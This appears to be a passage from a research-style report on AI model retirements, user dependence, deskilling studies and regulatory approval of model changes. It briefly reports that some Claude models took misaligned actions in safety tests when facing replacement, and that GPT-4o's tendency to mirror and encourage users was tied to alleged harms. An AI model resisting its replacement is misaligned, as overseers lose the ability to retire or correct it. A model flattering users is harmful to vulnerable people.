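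On the same assumption, an old model costs the least per customer to keep while many people use it. Eight machines may pay for themselves when 10,000 customers share them, but almost certainly not when ten do. So a provider has the least reason to retire a model when the most people depend on it. Providers' stated reasons fit this pattern fairly well. When OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would retire several old GPT models, it cited their "declining usage", along with reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model. Databricks considers a model's popularity and its use in production when it sets a retirement date.

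A provider can still retire a popular model to free up capacity. Machines that serve an old model profitably might earn more running a new one, and in 2026 providers have new models every few weeks. Anthropic doesn't publish what its old models cost to run, so outsiders can't tell how close any particular decision to retire one was.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement, keeps the transcripts, and records any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then published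 a support page for those users. Anthropic made these commitments partly because some Claude models took misaligned actions in safety tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

A provider that keeps a retired model's weights can bring the model back later, but keeping them doesn't keep customers' applications running in the meantime. Anthropic hopes to offer past models again at some point, and some people could still use Claude Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026.

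### 5,139 changes of model

In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University in Seoul studied how customers respond to retirements. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short description) that named a retired model alongside words such as "migrate" or "shutdown". The search covered January 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or interfaces that the provider had already shut down.

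Two graduate researchers then independently reviewed 300 of the matched commits and judged only 62% to be migrations away from a retired model. Many of the others just updated a list of models or mentioned the name in passing. These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim corrected the estimates. The correction raised the share of commits about retired models made after the shutdown date from 72% to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

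Customers usually had plenty of time to migrate, but the median migration came 158 days after the announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. Of the migrations that were late, meaning after the shutdown, 9% came within a week of it and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

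In 94% of the migrations, programmers edited source code instead of just a settings file, which Kim takes as a sign that they had written the model's name directly into the program. For most applications the edit was tiny. The table gives the median size of the change for each type:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
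| Agent, or uses tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last row is based on only 62 commits. In the hand-checked sample, the three heavier types were closer together, at eight or nine files and 224 to 411 lines. Either way, fine-tuned or heavily built-up applications take far more work to move than simple ones, yet the teams running the heavier applications were only slightly less likely to be late.

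The number of lines changed also doesn't reflect the work of finding negative flips. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite or an evaluation, so many programmers seem to have changed the model name and checked only that answers came back.

Most failures were obvious, because the program received a "404" error and a feature stopped working. But in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the failure had been silent, because the program caught the error and showed the user something else, such as an apology, an empty result or demonstration data. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. In another, the AI analysis had failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sometimes switching to the new model's name didn't fix the program, because the replacement model rejected settings that the old one had accepted.

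Few customers left the provider that had retired their model. Kim found that 8% of the 2,236 commits that named a destination moved to another company. A further 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Customers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest.

### How many applications really broke

In the hand-checked sample, the two readers classed 40% of the genuine migrations that came after shutdown as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. These figures suggest less breakage than Kim's summary, which describes the late migrations as coming after the application had started to fail. If 82% of migrations were late and 40% of those were repairs, then emergency repairs made up about a third of all migrations. The true share could be higher, because programmers don't always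 mention breakage in a commit message. It could also be lower for software that people rely on, because GitHub has many experiments and abandoned projects whose owners may not care when they stop working.

Kim could not see projects that never migrated, so the 82% understates the damage if their owners still wanted them to work. Kim also could not see careful teams that changed a model name months in advance without naming the old model in the message, and including those teams would lower the figure. The search covered only public code, so it provides little evidence about a bank or a hospital with contracts and staff to monitor retirement dates.

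Kim's main recommendation to providers is to give longer notice. These are some of the retirements behind it, with the share of late migrations before correction for false matches:

| Retired model or interface | Days' notice | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | 179 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
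| o1-mini | 182 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

The last row stands out, and it concerns an interface rather than a model. Customers who used the Assistants API had to rewrite part of their programs, which takes planning, whereas those who used GPT-4 Turbo could often just change the model name. OpenAI had also announced a replacement interface five months before the one-year notice began. The low figure may therefore reflect the kind of change as much as the length of the notice.

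The other rows follow no clear pattern. With about six months' notice, from 59% to 97% of migrations were late. Across thirteen retirements, Kim found a correlation of −0.53 between notice and lateness, where −1 would mean that longer notice always went with fewer late migrations and 0 would mean no relation. A correlation that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Without the Assistants API and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose announcement date Kim could not establish, the correlation weakens to about −0.3.

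Kim also estimated from individual commits that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by about 61%. If 90% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice, 78% would be late with 120 days, 67% with 180 days and 44% with a year. This estimate looks much firmer because it uses thousands of commits, but customers affected by the same retirement all had the same notice, so the commits amount to only a dozen or so different cases. Apart from Gemini, every notice of 114 days or less on Kim's list also came from Anthropic, and every longer one came from OpenAI, so the result may reflect differences between the two companies' customers. Longer notice very probably helps some people, but we can't tell how much from this study.

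According to Kim, Google decided in early March to postpone the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, which allowed another test of the effect of a deadline. If customers worked towards the date, migrations should have slowed after the change and jumped around the new deadline. Migrations fell only from 28.5 to 23.5 a week, and did not jump after the shutdown. By contrast, in the week after each of three Claude retirements, the number of fixes rose to 25 times its earlier level.

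Kim suggests that Google may have turned the model off gradually, or that few of the projects really depended on it. The comparison may also start from the wrong week, because Google's release notes gave the June 1 date on February 18. In addition, GitHub's search returns only a limited number of results, which could have hidden a peak. Kim says this limit probably affected Gemini 2.0 Flash more than any other model.

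### Breakage has not stopped the providers

Even on a cautious reading of the evidence, retirements broke a lot of software, but providers continued them. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, after 62 days' notice, and the wave of emergency fixes followed. That same day, it gave users of Claude 3 Haiku 60 days' notice, and it has given about 60 days for every retirement since. OpenAI also kept to its planned retirement date for the Assistants API.

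This counts against a strong claim that hosted models freeze. When a provider retires a model, its customers bear most of the damage. They repair their applications, and about nine in ten keep paying the same provider. The provider loses few users, whereas a browser maker would lose more if its browser stopped working with some websites. This is partly because rival providers retire models too, and partly because customers have to change the model's name anyway and will find it easiest to choose the successor.

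The evidence is weaker for large customers. A retirement that annoys ten thousand hobbyists may do a provider less harm than one that breaks a single government contract, and private negotiations with large customers don't appear on GitHub. The retired models are also a biased sample because they exclude any model that was too entangled to retire. Such a model would be an old one whose retirement the provider kept postponing.

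### Postponements and exceptions

OpenAI's first GPT-4 snapshot, from March 2023, came fairly close to that description. In June 2023, OpenAI said it would retire the snapshot in June 2024 at the earliest. It closed the snapshot to new users in January 2024 but didn't set a final date until September 2025, when it chose March 26, 2026. That gave the snapshot a life of about three years and put its retirement 21 months after the earliest date OpenAI had given. OpenAI has never said whether customers asked for the extra time. The long wait would make sense if it was cheaper for OpenAI to let customers leave gradually than to force them to switch.

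An earlier case suggests that users' objections can delay a shutdown. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex code-writing models on March 23. A list from July that year gives a shutdown date of January 4, 2024 for one of them, code-davinci-002, so it evidently remained available after March 23, at least to some users.

Most other postponements have lasted weeks or months. OpenAI planned to withdraw its GPT-4o realtime preview, a voice model, on March 24, 2026, but withdrew it on May 7 instead. In April, Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on its cloud platform for businesses from June 17, 2026, to October 16. In September, it postponed the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from October 2 to March 15, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

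Google doesn't give its reasons, but two customers' questions show why some people can't simply switch to the recommended replacement, for reasons unrelated to how well it answers. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness application says that its AI processing must stay in Canada, but the newer Gemini models seemed to be available only in the United States, in the European Union or with no fixed location. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* concerns a fine-tuned model that processes requests in large batches, which Google's documentation said fine-tuned versions of the newer models couldn't do.

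Both customers were also unsure how long they had. The first had been emailed a shutdown date of October 20, but Google's documentation appeared to give October 16. The second found October 20 in the documentation for one Google service and no shutdown date in the documentation for another. According to the email to the first customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash would also enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October, so some customers may have been able to keep using the model after it was retired from the ordinary service.

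OpenAI has also made exceptions in ChatGPT. It removed GPT-4o during the GPT-5 release, restored it after users objected, and retired it for good on February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It retired GPT-5 for most users the same day, but gave large organisations on its Enterprise plan until February 19, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI says that some API developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. They have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish who has done so or at what price. The customer pays for the machines that the old model occupies, which removes the provider's main reason for withdrawing it. A model could therefore keep running for years at the organisations that find it hardest to replace, even after small businesses lose access to it.

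## People and organisations that cannot do without the model

A large organisation may be able to pay OpenAI to keep an old model running. Individual users can't, but so many complained about losing GPT-4o in August 2025 that OpenAI brought it back. This is the best-documented case of people refusing to give up a model. Those users were attached to GPT-4o in particular, but other people depend on AI whichever model they use, because they have stopped practising the work themselves or never learned it.

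### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Users began protesting within hours of losing access to GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o," and within days paying users could choose the model again. Altman also said that OpenAI would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. In October, Altman promised to keep it available to paying adults, according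 to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others objected to OpenAI choosing for them, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai thinks this loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a shared protest about users' rights, although the posts only show that the two tended to appear together. The posts came from 381 accounts, so the percentages describe the campaign rather than ChatGPT's users in general.

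Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts, up to the end of March 2026, and found that people were also complaining about changes to GPT-4o while they could still use it. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. A provider can therefore limit what a model does without retiring it, but attached users are likely to notice.

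On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, and The Decoder reports that it could be several hundred thousand. The percentage probably understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.

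More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o, including one that called for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said that a persona on the model had made her feel understood, and she feared what the shutdown would do to others. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she expected some users to grieve as they would for a friend.

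Some users tried to build their own version through the API, where GPT-4o was still available. This could only partly work, because OpenAI removed the API alias for the version ChatGPT had used on February 17 and, according to Wu, had never released a dated snapshot of it. The newest remaining snapshot was from November 2024, and OpenAI will retire GPT-4o from the API in January 2027.

OpenAI kept to its February date, so the protest delayed the retirement by 190 days. OpenAI said the complaints had also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It then cited those improvements as a reason it could retire GPT-4o, so responding to the protesters seems to have made the model easier to remove.

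Keeping GPT-4o available also carried risks. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by The Decoder. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. These are allegations and self-selected reports, so they can't show how often the model harmed people. But if the officials were right, the protest kept a riskier model in use for another six months. Users loved the model partly for its tendency to mirror and encourage them, which OpenAI had already had to tone down by rolling back an update in April 2025. Users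 may therefore be most attached to some of the models that a provider has most reason to withdraw.

### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its Claude app. Developers can also request access through the API, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers, inside and outside the company, were especially fond of the model. Anthropic also considered it the company's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024.

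Part of the decision concerned the model itself, although Anthropic is unsure whether its models have any moral status. In the retirement interview, Opus 3's answers expressed an interest in continuing to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter to publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff read each essay and post it unedited. Anthropic warns that the way it asks questions in these interviews can affect a model's answers.

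Keeping Opus 3 available to the users most attached to it is less disruptive than reversing a retirement, because everyone else moves on and new releases go ahead as planned. It is weak evidence of ossification, since Anthropic chose to keep the model and was not forced to. But keeping old models running is expensive, and Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. The arrangement also suits a model that its owner considers safe, so it would have done little for OpenAI, whose officials reportedly wanted people to stop using GPT-4o.

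### Endoscopists with and without AI

Many of GPT-4o's users might be satisfied with a newer model if it were warm enough. But if a hospital's doctors have become worse at working without AI, which researchers call deskilling, a newer model would not prepare the hospital for losing AI altogether.

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Endoscopists look for adenomas with a camera, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such a system with the three months after. In the later period, the doctors used AI for some patients but not for others.

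The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that nineteen experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 procedures without AI (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But neither patients nor periods were randomised, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have mattered.

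*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial at three Norwegian clinics that found no such loss. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a simpler measure that doesn't need a laboratory test.

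| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before, but the confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland the odds were 31% lower, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower. The Norwegian result counts against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

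Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the rest. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely and may have recovered. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have kept their skills because they never relied on AI, as they found no more polyps with it than without it. The less experienced doctors had on average well over a year of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could hide some deskilling, and three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

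If the timing explanation is right, a hospital that loses its AI should expect detection to worsen and then recover. That is much better than a permanent loss, but some patients would have their colonoscopy before detection recovered.

### Italy's ban and ChatGPT's outages

Researchers can also study what happens when many people lose a model on the same day. At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians got it back about four weeks later. Two teams used GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries.

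Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of more than 36,000 GitHub users in the four working days before and after Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall, though slightly less on routine jobs such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, at least for the first two days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

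Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users for four months and reached a less encouraging conclusion. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and cut programmers' uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more. Beginners' productivity gained the most from access, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The longer period probably makes this study a better guide to ordinary work than the earlier one, because four days is a short time in a software project. The finding on languages also complicates the worry about deskilling, since these programmers seem to have learned more with ChatGPT.

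*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices depend on expectations, so this gap reflects investors' fears as well as any work the firms lost.

Shorter interruptions have also had visible effects. Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University and two colleagues identified eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, averaging about two hours each. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume was roughly 10% below its usual level. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by small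 investors fell by 5.6% during outages.

All of this shows that people used ChatGPT and worked differently without it, but not that they had lost any ability. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it, which left little time for anyone to forget how to program. To detect deskilling, researchers need to measure how well the same people worked before they had the tool, as the Polish study did. People in Italy also still had access to AI during the ban. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working, and some people apparently got around the block with software that hides a user's location.

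### Four days without a chatbot

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea to give up every language model for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a DJ, a junior software developer and an English teacher. They put tasks off, sent emails in imperfect English and worked overtime. Several disliked asking other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, though some who tried it found people more helpful than the models. Participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

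Some participants did sound as if they had lost ability. The developer described becoming someone "who can't even catch a bug". A biology and brain engineering student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, doubted that it was possible, and had little wish to learn. But Oh and colleagues interpret the gaps mainly as a sign that people had organised their work around a tool that was always there, as they might around a car or a search engine. The study is too small and short to settle the matter. The participants also knew that the models would be back on the fifth day, so it was sensible to put tasks off until then.

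METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that programmers' reluctance to work without AI was interfering with its research (METR, 2026). It pays experienced programmers to do their own tasks and decides at random whether they may use AI for each one. In a study that began in August 2025, more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot when used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

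METR thinks the main reason is that programmers now expect AI to save them a lot of time, but METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably still write code without AI, but they didn't want to. An owner deciding whether to withdraw a system may face as much opposition from users who don't want to work without it as from users who can't.

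People who learn a job with AI from the start are more likely to be unable to do it without AI. Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant saved them only about two minutes, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores seemed to depend a good deal on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups were very small, people chose their own approach, and a quiz on the same day may not predict long-term skill. Still, the result suggests that an organisation could lose its fallback more slowly, as experienced staff who kept their skills retire and are replaced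 by people who never developed them.

### A mathematical model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to work out when this kind of reliance becomes permanent. Their model has two main quantities, both between 0 and 1. H is people's own capability at some kind of work, and D is the share of that work they delegate to AI. Capability changes over time according to

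dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part of the equation before −β describes learning. People learn only from the share of the work they still do themselves (1 − D), and they improve more slowly as they approach full capability (1 − H). Learning is also proportional to H + ε, where H is what they can already do and ε, set to 0.01, represents what teaching can do for someone who starts from nothing. The last term describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

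With α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and a capability of 0.8, someone who delegates 20% of the work gains 0.013 per period from practice and loses 0.008 to forgetting, so they slowly improve. Someone who delegates 80% gains 0.003 and loses 0.032, so their capability declines.

A second equation describes how D changes. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is higher than their own, and when those around them delegate. This creates a loop, because delegating reduces people's capability, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of K:

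| Capability of the AI (K) | Where people's own capability settles |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

When K is near 0.85, a small improvement in the AI therefore causes a large drop in human capability. The drop occurs between about 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the settings. Park and colleagues compared models' benchmark scores with those of human experts. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and every later model they checked scored at least 0.94.

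Park and colleagues also conclude that the loss is practically irreversible, and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. While the AI is available, people delegate nearly everything and get no practice. If it disappears, they practise again, but the factor (H + ε) keeps learning slow while their capability, H, is close to zero. If ε were zero, someone who had lost all capability could never regain any. The irreversibility therefore comes from the assumption that people learn in proportion to what they already know.

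That claim is stronger than the equation justifies. Learning starts slowly but speeds up as capability returns. If a person at half capability needs one year of practice without AI to reach 0.9, then by the same equation a person starting from zero needs about three years. Similarly, when Park and colleagues made ε 25 times smaller, recovery took only 2.8 times as long. Recovery would take centuries only if learning were extremely slow for everyone, including people who are already competent. A whole profession might have a harder time recovering than one person if nobody were left to teach it.

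The model also rests on little data. To estimate how fast endoscopists forget, Park and colleagues took the 21% relative fall in the Polish study, assumed it had happened over 12 weeks, and chose the β that reproduces it. Almost any forgetting curve can be fitted to a single data point. They acknowledge that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The Norwegian trial casts some doubt on the rates as well.

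The model's results do support holding fallback drills. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of the work without AI raised their capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but 0.31 is still low. People had to do 40% of the work without AI to bring their capability above 0.5.

### The AI lock-in argument

*Position*, a paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI safety research has neglected dependence. They call the problem AI lock-in: people rely on AI so heavily that they lose skills and the ability to function independently, which leaves society vulnerable if the systems fail or are compromised. They think this has already begun for individuals, societies and countries, and that a service disruption or an international conflict could make it much worse.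 They want people to prepare at each level before the dependence becomes irreversible. Their case relies on detailed scenarios, which show how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, explains why sensible people might let themselves become dependent on a model. Each person saves time by accepting an AI's answer without checking it. If everyone does so, collective knowledge gets worse, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all kept checking. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for the group. This differs from Arthur's lock-in, in which people stay with a technology because so many others use it. Hila thinks that better communication and institutional rules, such as a requirement to check, could prevent the problem.

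One objection is that people have handed skills to machines for centuries and have mostly been fine. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and few accountants do long division by hand. People don't generally treat this as a crisis, because the machines are reliable and free up time for more useful things.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that people who rely on language models could lose several connected abilities at once, including reasoning, writing and judgement, and that models are not yet reliable enough in these areas to make the loss safe. The concern about reliability weakens as models improve, but the concern about losing several abilities at once seems stronger. A person who is bad at arithmetic can still notice that a calculator's total of $4,000 for a sandwich is wrong, but someone who has stopped exercising judgement may not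 notice bad advice.

Park and colleagues tested the idea that people will put the saved time to better use. They extended their model to two skills, so that people who delegate one can spend more time practising the other. Total capability rose slightly, but only while the AI was poor at the second skill, and people lost both skills once the AI was good at both.

The comparison with calculators also leaves out who controls the machine. A calculator still works after its maker goes out of business, whereas a hosted model stops when the provider retires it. Several companies sell similar models, so most users who have forgotten how to do a task can switch to another model if theirs is retired. Switching doesn't help, though, if every available model has the same fault, or if a conflict cuts a country off from all of them.

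Even people who have kept their skills may be unable to take over from an AI if the equipment has no manual controls. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that designers may leave these controls out, as with self-driving cars that have no steering wheel or industrial systems that a human cannot operate. An organisation would have to rebuild such equipment before it could withdraw the AI.

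## Where replacement needs approval or is out of the provider's hands

Even when a better model is ready and users are happy to switch, someone may have to test or approve it first. In medicine, this can take longer than the notice a provider gives before retiring the old one. In other cases, the provider has distributed copies of a model that it can no longer access, so it can't replace them.

### Medical devices

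A company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical software in the United States. The most common route is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The clearance covers the device as the company described it. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the company has to file again and wait for an answer. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time the company spends answering its questions.

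A maker of ordinary equipment may go years without making a change that requires a new application. AI software can need repeated adjustment to work well, as the National Law Review points out, and each adjustment could require a separate application. Because every application takes time and money, makers have a reason to save up small improvements or never release them.

The delay is worse for a device that relies on a hosted model. If the provider gives 60 days' notice of retirement, the minimum that Anthropic promises, a maker that finished testing and filed for clearance on the first day could easily still be waiting when the old model was shut down. The maker could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, where no provider can retire it.

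### Approving changes in advance

A device maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the planned changes without filing again. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, this works for 510(k) clearance, de novo authorisation and premarket approval, the three main routes to market. The FDA published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

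*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the parts of such a plan. The table gives an invented example for software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy.

| Part of the plan | What the maker describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Which changes it expects to make | Retraining on images from two new cameras |
| Method | How it will develop, test and release them | Test on 1,000 polyps in recordings the software has never seen; release only if it finds at least 900, and at least 88% with each camera |
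| Impact assessment | What the changes could improve or harm | Better results with the new cameras, but a risk of missing flat polyps, so the test includes plenty of them |

If the retrained software finds 930 polyps and does well enough with each camera, the maker can release it at once. If it finds 930 overall but only 84% of the polyps with one of the cameras, the plan doesn't cover the release, and the maker has to improve the software or file a new application.

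A new version can pass the plan's tests and still miss polyps that the old version found. Suppose the old version found 900 of the 1,000 polyps. A new version that finds 930 could have gained 70 and lost 40, and it would pass the test above despite those 40 negative flips. The maker could add a limit on negative flips to the plan, but it would have to run both versions on the same recordings to check it.

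The larger limitation is that a maker can plan only for changes it can foresee. A maker can easily describe retraining on a new camera's images years ahead, but it is much harder to describe replacing a language model with a successor that doesn't exist yet, or repairing a fault that nobody has found. Plans therefore help most with routine improvements, and probably least with the unpleasant surprises that Collingridge worried about.

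A maker can still withdraw a faulty device at any time, but it needs permission to replace it with a changed version, so validation requirements slow replacement but not removal. The option to withdraw is less reassuring to a hospital whose doctors can't do the work without the device.

### Europe's high-risk systems and American banks

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system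 keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial modifications, much like changes covered by the FDA's plans.

These duties apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU set these dates in July 2026, postponing the original ones. In most of the listed areas the provider does the assessment itself, so a change may require a lot of testing and paperwork but doesn't have to wait for a regulator.

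Two details of the Act could encourage people to leave systems as they are. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought takes on the provider's duties. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the new duties for years by never improving it much.

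American banks have validated their models for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that shaped the practice. They told banks to have people who had not built a model check whether its method made sense, whether it kept working in use, and how its predictions compared with what happened. The guidance applied to models a bank bought as well as its own, and banks were also supposed to plan for a supplier's model becoming unavailable.

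That kind of checking is hard to fit into the short life of a hosted model. Suppose a bank needs four months to validate a model that the provider will retire a year after release. Even if the bank starts on release day, it gets only eight months of use, and it has to start validating the successor four months into them. Such an organisation has a strong reason to prefer open-weight models, which it can validate once and keep. Strict checks combined with fast retirements may therefore push the most careful customers towards open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

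### The case for waiting

This delay has some value because updates aren't reliably improvements. Even a model that is better on average introduces negative flips, which are errors on cases the old model got right, and in a hospital one of those errors can be a missed cancer.

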